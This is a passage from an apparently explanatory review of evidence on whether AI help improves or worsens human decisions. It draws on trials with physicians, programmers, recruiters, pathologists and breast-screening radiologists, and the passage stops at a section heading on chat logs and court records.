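(110 − 23) / 736 = 11.8 percentage points

Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The benefit would have disappeared only if each answer changed from right to wrong had mattered about 4.8 times as much as a corrected one.

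The adoption rate was 64.3% (110 of 171) and the resistance rate was 64.6% (31 of 48). These rates account for 17 of the 23 spoiled answers. In the other six, a physician changed a right answer even though CORA had agreed with it, which the simple formula assumes never happens.

Physicians gained so much mainly because CORA was usually right when they disagreed with it. The counts imply that it was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have done about five points better by copying every answer. But they would also have repeated all of its errors.

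The average hides a sharp difference in how physicians behaved when they thought a passage supported CORA's answer.

| | No passage seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Resistance rate | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Without apparent support, physicians switched to CORA's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 8% of those where it was wrong. With apparent support, the rates were 77% and 65%. Physicians became much more willing to follow CORA and less able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

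It was still reasonable for physicians to give weight to the citations. When a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 84% of cases with apparent support and 67% of cases without it. Physicians gained 93 right answers and lost 15 in the cases with apparent support, and gained 17 and lost two in the others. Refusing to trust citations would have saved some right answers but prevented many more corrections.

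A cited passage can mislead a doctor even if everything in it is true. Suppose a doctor asks which drug to give a pregnant woman with severe acne, and the system recommends one and cites a guideline on treating severe acne. The guideline is genuine and discusses the drug, but it may not mention pregnancy. Chanda and colleagues call the general problem "grounding miscalibration", meaning that how well a source appears to support an answer is not a reliable sign of whether the answer is right. They argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because the doctor believes she has checked the answer.

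The experiment does not prove that citations caused physicians to give up right answers. Every physician saw citations and judged them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already persuaded by a wrong answer may have read the cited passage more generously, and one unsure of her own answer may have been more willing both to accept the passage and to switch. The physician was initially right and CORA was wrong in only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals for resistance are 17% to 53% when the passage appeared to support CORA's answer and 79% to 100% when it did not, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

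Some of the overall gain may also have come from thinking about each question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The questions also favoured CORA, because the researchers used only those for which its search had found what it rated as enough material, fewer than half of the questions they had collected. On harder questions, CORA would have had less to cite and might have been wrong more often.

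Chanda and colleagues propose testing the effect of citations by pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only share their topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. They also suggest that a system could warn users when its search finds little, or label which passages prove an answer and which are only about the same subject. But wrong labels could make the problem worse, because they would give physicians a second false reason to believe the answer.

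The 92% resistance rate at least suggests that doctors can keep a right answer when they look for evidence against it and find the AI's case weak. They would not have to become suspicious of every answer, through experience or training, to do this. It is harder to recognise a weak case when the AI cites a real source on the right disease.

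## Randomised comparisons of work with and without AI

Randomised comparisons are the most direct test of whether AI help is worse than none. Researchers don't plant errors in the AI's output, and people who have the tool can follow it, ignore it or waste time on it. The difference in results between the groups with and without AI includes the effects of all these responses.

Most recent trials with doctors have found a gain from using AI. The clearest loss was among experienced programmers in early 2025, who took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

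A randomised trial measures the effect of having the AI tool available. If half the doctors in the AI group never open the chatbot and the other half score 10 points higher because of it, the trial will show an average gain of 5 points. Researchers can compare doctors who used the tool with those who didn't, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Researchers also choose the tasks, and a tool that is wrong on 5% of the questions in a trial may be wrong on 20% of the questions people bring to it at work.

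### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues asked members of the public to judge medical scenarios using either a chatbot or their usual sources. The models did well on their own, but the people who consulted them did no better than the people who didn't. A heise online news report on the trial, *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, contrasts this finding with the near-perfect results that models such as GPT-4o achieve on tests of medical knowledge.

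The conversations were part of the problem. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of them and found that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information.

Suppose a man has a sore calf after a long flight and has also become short of breath. He tells the chatbot only about the calf, and it suggests a strained muscle. That is reasonable given what he wrote, but the chatbot needed to ask about his breathing, because the full story would have pointed to a blood clot.

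Bean and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for direct patient care, and that existing tests and simulated conversations fail to predict results with real users. The trial found no gain from using the models, but it did not find a loss either. People who had no sources at all might have done worse than either group.

In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants who used GPT-4 did worse than consultants without it on a business problem chosen to be outside the model's ability. The result is therefore closer to a measure of the harm GPT-4 does when it is wrong than of its net effect on a consultant's work. It still matters in practice, because consultants can't reliably tell in advance which problems a model will get wrong.

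### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

In Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI did not make worse decisions than those with no AI, though some readers have taken the experiment as proof that good AI can be worse than none. Ethan Mollick writes in his popular book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than both those with low-quality AI and those with no AI, in a passage that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

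Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked them to pick applicants with strong mathematical ability for a software job. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each one had a known right answer. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their algorithm was and practised with it before judging the 32 applications that counted.

| Algorithm | Its accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy |
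|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% |

Recruiters scored slightly higher with the better algorithm than with none, though that gain could be due to chance. The one-point gap between recruiters using the weaker algorithm and those using the better one could easily be due to chance too. That gap came close to statistical significance only on a second score, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision.

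The timings also cast doubt on the idea that good AI made recruiters lazy. Recruiters without AI and those with the better algorithm both spent about 20 seconds on each application, while those with the weaker algorithm spent about ten seconds more. The weaker algorithm therefore seems to have made people work harder than they would have without AI. Dell'Acqua's model of effort does not predict this, because in that model people try hardest when they have no useful advice.

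Collins suspects that the wording of the instructions may have mattered more than the algorithms. Recruiters read that the better algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. If that wording explains the difference in effort, an employer could keep the better algorithm and describe it more cautiously.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

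METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial that found the 19% slowdown. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers worked on large public software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

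| | Estimated effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The programmers recorded their own times, but the result held up under other measures and methods of analysis.

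Screen recordings suggest that some of the extra time went to prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Programmers spent a larger share of their time on these activities when AI was allowed, and a smaller share writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time, or roughly 11 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it.

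These programmers caught many of the AI's mistakes, and the work they submitted was of similar quality with and without it. They mainly lost time, some of it spent checking the AI's output. They could have avoided this loss by working without the AI whenever they expected it not to help, which they were free to do. But they overestimated its value, and even after weeks of use they did not notice that they were slower with it.

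Some of the programmers may have accepted the delay in exchange for easier work. Several said that using AI took less effort, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown. If it did, the programmers may have considered themselves better off even though their projects moved more slowly.

The setting also limited how much the AI could help. The programmers slowed down more on tasks they knew better, and they said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. An earlier trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Becker and colleagues point out that tasks set by researchers usually require less background knowledge than real ones.

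### METR's later results

By early 2026, METR believed that AI was probably speeding programmers up, but it could no longer measure the effect well. It had begun a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). With AI allowed, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so either result could be chance.

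The true gain was probably larger because the experiment lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Some people would not join the study because they refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

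Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial, but the first trial showed how wrong their answers can be. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first trial was under way in March 2025, and its programmers were slower with AI but felt faster. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of speed, so the two results could both be true. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that the programmers in the trial had misjudged their speed.

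Counting code has a different weakness, which is that programmers can write more of it while working more slowly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a report by the AI company Anthropic that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the newer code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's economic models all imply that AI agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. In the 2025 trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they still finished later. However, an eightfold increase would be hard to explain by wordier code alone.

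### Physicians with language models

Trials of AI help for physicians at first showed no clear gain but have since shown fairly consistent gains. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, summarise three of these trials, including two by Goh and colleagues. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 did not diagnose cases significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did very well alone. In their 2025 trial, which tested decisions about managing a patient's care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

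In 2026, Everett and colleagues compared showing physicians an AI's opinion at the start of a diagnosis with using the AI for a second opinion. Both approaches improved on conventional resources. A wrong first opinion could steer the rest of the diagnosis, but in this trial any such harm was too small to cancel the benefit.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) also reports a gain, from a trial of a much newer model. In April 2026, 101 American generalist physicians wrote care plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

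The scoring may have made the gain look larger than it would be for patients. Specialists had rated a long list of possible actions for each case, and physicians lost points if they left out an appropriate one. If a doctor took a follow-up visit for granted and didn't write it down, the AI system that graded the plans often counted it as an omission. Language models tend to list such things, and the researchers had also used language models to draw up the options that the specialists rated. But a written plan that leaves out a necessary test can do harm, and the score gave the most weight to potentially severe errors.

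Physicians used the AI less than they could have. Some with access never consulted it, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. They left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and the AI's answers, so the physicians did have something to add to the AI's work.

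Bokov and colleagues also cite meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians using language models did better at diagnosis, on average, than clinicians alone. The gain varied widely. Publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish positive results more often than negative ones, may have exaggerated it.

### Pathologists reading lung tissue

A trial in lung pathology shows how AI can often mislead people when it is wrong and still do very little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which eight pathologists judged 658 cases, once with the model's predictions and once without. The two readings were four weeks apart, in randomised order. The tasks included deciding whether tissue was cancerous while the patient was still in surgery, and identifying where in the body a cancer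 had started.

Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76. All eight pathologists improved. Juniors gained 12.5 percentage points and seniors 4.4. The result was similar when the researchers used only each pathologist's first reading, so memory of the cases doesn't explain the improvement.

The pathologists saw 5,264 predictions, of which 120 were wrong. Their final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 readings (77.5%). Overreliance may not explain most of these matches, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right alone but gave the AI's wrong answer. Guo and colleagues count only these 12 readings, 0.2% of the total, as strict harm.

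The cases the model got wrong were also very hard for the pathologists, which limited both the harm the model could do and the pathologists' ability to correct it. The pathologists got at most 39 of those 120 readings right without AI and 26 with it, so the model's errors lowered their accuracy by no more than 11 percentage points.

The AI may not have caused all 12 harmful readings, because people sometimes give a different answer when they look at the same slide again. Pathologists were right alone but wrong with AI in 32 readings, and the model's prediction was correct in at least 19 of those. They went from wrong to right in 477 readings, so the benefit would have disappeared only if each new error had mattered about 15 times as much as each correction. Some errors in cancer diagnosis do matter that much more than others, but the figures combine missed cancers with less serious mistakes.

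This evidence has limits. Each case went to all eight pathologists, so if they all saw the same prediction, the 120 wrong predictions came from only 15 cases. Fifteen other cases might have misled people more. The model was also right about 97.7% of the time in the trial, and it may be less accurate elsewhere. On a task that the trial left out, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, it did much worse with new patients than in tests on past cases. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient whose cancer has spread above a random patient whose cancer hasn't, fell from 0.975 to 0.849.

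### Falling short of the AI alone

Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 meta-analysis that people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but often worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. When the AI alone is better, this shortfall doesn't show that AI help is worse than none, though readers can easily mistake it for such evidence. A pathologist whose accuracy rises from 83% to 92% with the help of a 98% accurate model has gained 9 points, even though she is still 6 points below the model.

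| | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung pathology (Guo and colleagues) | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| Recruiters, better algorithm (Dell’Acqua) | 72.3% | 74.4% | 85% |
| Recruiters, weaker algorithm (Dell’Acqua) | 72.3% | 75.4% | 75% |

People scored higher with AI than without it in every row, but in the first two they scored well below the AI itself. They fell short there because they relied on the AI too little, so warning them about its mistakes could have widened the gap.

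The two comparisons also answer different practical questions. If people do worse with a tool than without it, an employer should withdraw the tool or change how people use it. If they do better with the tool but worse than the tool alone, the employer might consider letting it decide without them. Collins argues for this in simple prediction tasks like the recruiters', where people using an 85% accurate algorithm were right only 74% of the time. But using the AI alone is often not an option. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, a model working alone was given the scenario directly, whereas a patient at home has to decide which symptoms to mention.

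Combining answers from people and AI can sometimes beat either alone, though the margins are small. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared online workers with the model GPT-5-mini on questions that included science problems, long texts and attempts at deception. On the main test questions, the workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9% of the time. The researchers then chose between the two answers based on how confident the workers and the model were. The best combination got 69.3% right, but the study was far too small to tell whether the 0.4-point gain over the model alone was real.

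One reason is that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The other is that the model was often just as confident when it was wrong, so its confidence did not reveal which questions to pass to people.

Xu and colleagues also showed workers the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, on questions where it had low confidence. Workers got 28.4% of these questions right alone and 38.3% with help, while the model alone got 37.7%. The help improved accuracy even though the model was wrong on most of the questions, because workers knew so little to begin with. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance.

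The paper describes this pattern as overreliance, because the help did not clearly improve results where people most needed to correct the model. But it didn't lower their average accuracy there either, so these results show no harm from the help when the model was wrong. Showing two answers may have helped, since the second can be right when the first is wrong. It may also have signalled that the question was open, but people still tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second.

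Another form of help did seem to make results worse on one kind of question. The model split each problem into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to people, and assembled the final answer. This improved results on long texts by 25 points but lowered them by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Only about 15 science questions were in the low-confidence set, so the size of the drop is unreliable.

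### Why the results differ

How well people did alone explains much of the difference between these trials, which fits the simple model of advice. The programmers knew their projects thoroughly, and AI slowed them down. Junior pathologists had more to learn from the AI model than senior ones and gained almost three times as much. Online workers gained from an AI model that was wrong most of the time.

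The AI's quality also matters, though less than its accuracy alone would suggest. Recruiters gained 12.5 points from a perfect algorithm but only about 2 from one that was right 85% of the time. Even with the perfect algorithm, they wrongly overrode about 15% of its recommendations.

AI output is harder to check in some tasks than in others. A pathologist can look at a prediction and the slide together, and in the trial, pathologists finished sooner with AI help. A programmer may have to read and test a hundred lines of unfamiliar code before deciding whether to keep it. Someone at home with a list of symptoms may have no way to check the answer.

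The AI in the pathology trial also read the slide directly, so it did not depend on the pathologist to describe it. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had to choose what to tell the chatbot, and they often left things out. Physicians probably choose better, because they know which details affect a diagnosis. That may be one reason language models have helped physicians more than they have helped the public.

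These trials differ in users, tasks and models at once, so they can't separate all the causes. METR came closest to testing better models with the same people when it compared results for programmers who returned from its earlier trial. The original group of 16 was 19% slower with AI, while the returning programmers were 18% faster. But only ten came back, and they chose which tasks to submit.

The consultants used GPT-4, and the programmers used models that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so neither negative result is a good estimate of how much models in late 2026 help or hurt. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes in code and need less correction, which would reduce one of the main causes of the programmers' slowdown. It would do less for the man with the sore calf, because even an expert model can't take his shortness of breath into account unless he mentions it, either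 unprompted or in answer to a question.

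## Diagnostic software in routine hospital use

Breast screening is one of the best-documented uses of computer help in everyday medicine. In the late 1990s, American radiologists began using software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Records of hundreds of thousands of women showed no clear benefit, and some radiologists may have missed more cancers with the software than without it. In January 2026, a large Swedish trial reported a clear gain from newer software, which the screening service also used differently.

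### How the early software worked

The early software searched each image for patterns that can indicate cancer, such as clusters of calcium specks, and marked the suspicious areas but gave no diagnosis. Radiologists were supposed to study the images first, then look at the marks and decide whether any mattered.

Nearly all the marks were false alarms, because the software made about two marks per woman and only about one in 200 screening mammograms came from a woman with cancer. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that, on the most optimistic view, the software would catch one cancer per 1,000 women that the radiologist would have missed. The radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks among those same 1,000 women.

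The software looked more useful than this in laboratory tests. In one, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was found only after a clear screening result. With the software, the radiologists detected 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also raised false alarms about 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. In ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer, the same changes would mean, per 1,000 women, about 70 extra false alarms and less than one extra cancer found.

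Hospitals also had a financial reason to use the software. Lehman and colleagues report that radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. The next year Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payments for using it. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

### What the screening records showed

*Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist calls back for more tests. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist clears.

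| | Sensitivity without software | Sensitivity with software | Specificity without software | Specificity with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven centres, before and after adopting it | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| All radiologists (Lehman and colleagues) | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| The 107 radiologists who worked both ways (Lehman and colleagues) | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

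The seven centres in the first row adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, while researchers were following 222,135 women at 43 centres in three American states. After adopting it, they called back about 31 more women per 1,000 screened, and about three more per 1,000 had a biopsy. They found almost the same number of cancers, 4.20 per 1,000 women compared with 4.15 before. The rise in sensitivity could easily be chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer.

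A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres found a much smaller increase in false alarms, so the first seven centres were probably not typical. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% at the centres that adopted the software, while sensitivity did not change.

Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms taken from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without the software. With it, they found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 examinations, versus 0.9 without it). These growths are less dangerous than invasive cancers, so finding more of them does not necessarily save lives.

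The most worrying result is that the 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time missed about 17% of cancers with it and 10% without it. Because this compares radiologists with themselves, the difference can't be explained by weaker radiologists being more likely to have the software. But they used it at some workplaces and not at others, so their patients and equipment may have differed too, and they may have turned to it for the more difficult images. Most of them used it for the great majority of their work, and the group's unaided readings probably included only about 230 cancers. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result.

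Records like these are useful for showing that a large benefit did not occur. If the software had caught one extra cancer per 1,000 women, the two groups in Lehman and colleagues' data should have differed by about that much, unless the women screened with the software had much less cancer. Records can also show that a tool itself is inaccurate. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

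Records are much less reliable as evidence of small effects, because a change in patients or staff could also produce them. Adding more women to the records doesn't rule out those causes, and researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as age.

### Cancers the software did not mark

Experiments with mammogram readers suggest how software meant to draw attention to cancers could make people miss them. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, along with the software's marks. The researchers had chosen cases on which the software did badly, so it had marked the right place for only ten of the cancers. Another 19 readers later judged the same images without the software.

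| | Called back with the software | Called back without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks at all | 21% | 46% |

Readers with the software did worst, both in absolute terms and compared with the other group, when the images had no marks. The software marked so many harmless spots that an unmarked set stood out, and readers may have taken the lack of marks as a sign that the woman was healthy. Some may then have searched less carefully, while others may have noticed something odd but decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) likewise mention reports that doctors are most likely to stop looking for evidence when a machine calls a case normal.

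Some readers didn't notice how badly the software was doing. All the readers had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers, and in this one it missed two-thirds. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found its marks more useful this time because fewer were distracting.

The comparison probably exaggerates the harm. Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group without the software called back more women in every category, including slightly more healthy women. Those readers may have been more cautious, but that would not easily explain why the gap was so much wider for unmarked cancers. That wider gap remained when the researchers left out six cancers that were probably invisible on the images. Readers then called back 33% of the unmarked cancers with the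 software and 54% without it.

Patient Care, a medical trade publication, reports a smaller effect from another reading study. Of the cancers the software did not mark, doctors found 37.4% without the software and 30.1% with it. Of those it marked, they found 82.7% without it and 83.1% with it. At those rates, the software would have to mark about 95% of cancers for the gain on marked ones to offset the loss on the rest.

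### Stronger and weaker readers

In the earlier British trial, 50 readers judged the same 180 cases with and without the software, and on average their sensitivity and specificity hardly changed. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data to see whether gains and losses had cancelled out.

The researchers rated each cancer's difficulty by how many readers missed it when working alone. They rated each reader by the share of women with cancer she called back, minus the share of healthy women she called back. With the software, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six strongest readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

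This fits the simple model of advice, in which a tool helps people less when they do well alone or when it makes the same mistakes as they do. The software correctly marked most of the easier cancers but only about a quarter of the harder ones, which were the ones readers most needed help with.

The estimated loss among the strongest readers comes from about 90 pairs of readings, with a confidence interval of 3 to 26 points. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the data. Some of the loss may be regression to the mean, since people selected for unusually good scores tend to do worse the next time, even without a computer. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because readers' overall ratings were only weakly related to how many cancers they found. But the six strongest readers found 40% of the harder cancers alone, compared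 with 29% for everyone else, so their scores could still have fallen towards the average.

### The Swedish trial

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women who entered the trial in 2021 and 2022. For the half screened without AI, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is standard practice in Sweden.

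| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier report on the trial, which Sánchez summarises. That report also found that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, so the screening service found more cancers with less work and without raising more false alarms.

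Cancers that appear between screenings are an important check because they include those the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase these cancers by more than 20%, and the result met that standard.

The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. The group sizes given in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply that the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer between screenings. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed hidden until at least the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone.

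*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The early American software, by contrast, had mainly increased diagnoses of less dangerous growths in the milk ducts. But the Swedish trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it can't settle whether the benefit is real.

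The Swedish sensitivity of 80.5% is not comparable with the higher American figures. Lehman and colleagues counted cancers that appeared within a year of screening, while the Swedish researchers counted them for up to two years. American radiologists also called back about 9% of women, compared with about 2% in Sweden, so they caught more cancers but also raised many more false alarms.

### What changed

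The newer software is much better at recognising healthy images than the early software, which marked so many of them that nobody could have used it without a human reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system, different from the one in the Swedish trial, on 115,973 British mammograms. Working alone, the system cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first human reader. It also detected 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the reader.

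The Swedish software also did a different job from the early American software, which had added marks to every woman's images for a radiologist to check. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the Swedish program is a neural network, which learns from example images. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10, where cancer was most likely, went to two radiologists. The rest went to one, which saved radiologists time on low-risk images. The radiologists could also use the program's findings in their decisions.

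The scores are far from perfect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in the Swedish trial gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45% of those that appeared between screenings. A low score could reassure a radiologist who would otherwise have looked harder, just as unmarked images seem to have reassured the British readers. If that happened in Sweden, the trial's totals already include the harm, and the service still found more cancers overall.

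The trial changed both the software and the way it was used, so it can't show how much each contributed. A hospital that bought the same program but had one radiologist read each image might get a different result. Medical Dialogues also notes that the radiologists in the trial were moderately to highly experienced, so less experienced ones might respond differently to the scores.

A good trial result also doesn't guarantee that software will work equally well elsewhere. The British researchers ran Google's system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system flagged a woman. A hospital that skipped this step could get more false alarms or miss more cancers than it expected, so hospitals have good reason to keep checking their records after a successful trial.

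### Computer-read heart tracings

Computers also read electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. They check for conditions such as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Doctors often treat it with blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, so a false diagnosis can put a healthy person at risk.

*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Doctors accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary blood thinners and drugs to control the heartbeat. Unlike the errors planted in the mammogram experiments, these mistakes affected the treatment of real patients.

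The doctors rejected about three-quarters of the wrong labels, perhaps because they could check the tracing. But these figures cover only false alarms. If the computer also caught cases of atrial fibrillation that doctors would have missed, it may have prevented some strokes and done more good than harm overall.

### When doctors get worse without the tool

Comparisons of work with and without a tool usually treat people's unaided ability as fixed, but using the tool may gradually change it. In colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can point them out on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of patients in whom she finds at least one adenoma.

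Randomised trials show that AI helps doctors find adenomas during colonoscopy while it is switched on. Sánchez describes one trial in which the adenoma detection rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. In the first trial, the gain was mainly in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

A Polish study published in 2025 measured how often doctors found adenomas without the AI's help, before and after they began using it routinely. The rate fell from 28.4% of patients to 22.4%. One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to point out adenomas and had lost some of the habit of searching for themselves. Vicente and Matute saw a related effect in their simulated diagnostic task, where people kept making the aid's mistakes after it was removed.

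Sánchez treats the Polish result as a reason for further research, not as proof, because the study compared two periods without random assignment. The later patients may have been younger, for example, and so had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors may have had less time for each examination, or kept the AI for patients they thought were at higher risk. Detection rates also vary widely for other reasons. Without AI, doctors in one of the randomised trials found adenomas in twice as many patients as doctors in the other. A stronger study would also follow, over the same months, similar doctors who never had the AI.

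If the loss of skill is real, it could make later trials misleading. Suppose a hospital introduces the AI, its doctors' unaided detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the hospital then runs its first trial. The AI will seem to help by six percentage points more than it would have before the decline, because the trial compares it with the doctors' weakened performance.

Doctors could still find more adenomas overall. If the AI raises a doctor's original detection rate by 9 to 14 points when it is on, and past use of it lowers that rate by six points when it is off, her average rate rises as long as she has the AI for more than about 30% to 40% of her examinations. Patients are worse off if she examines them on a day when the system is down, or at a clinic that never bought it.

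## Chat logs and court records of unnoticed errors

People who get a bad answer from a chatbot usually don't complain. Potts and Sudhof looked for failures in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the failures they found, the user gave no sign of noticing. In 12% the user reacted to the problem, and in the other 9% the user reacted to one problem but missed another.

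Lawyers' mistakes with AI are more likely to be discovered, because opponents and judges look up the cases that lawyers cite. By November 2026, a public database listed more than 2,300 court cases involving false material from AI. Chat logs and court records both contain errors from ordinary use, not errors planted by researchers.

### How the conversations got their labels

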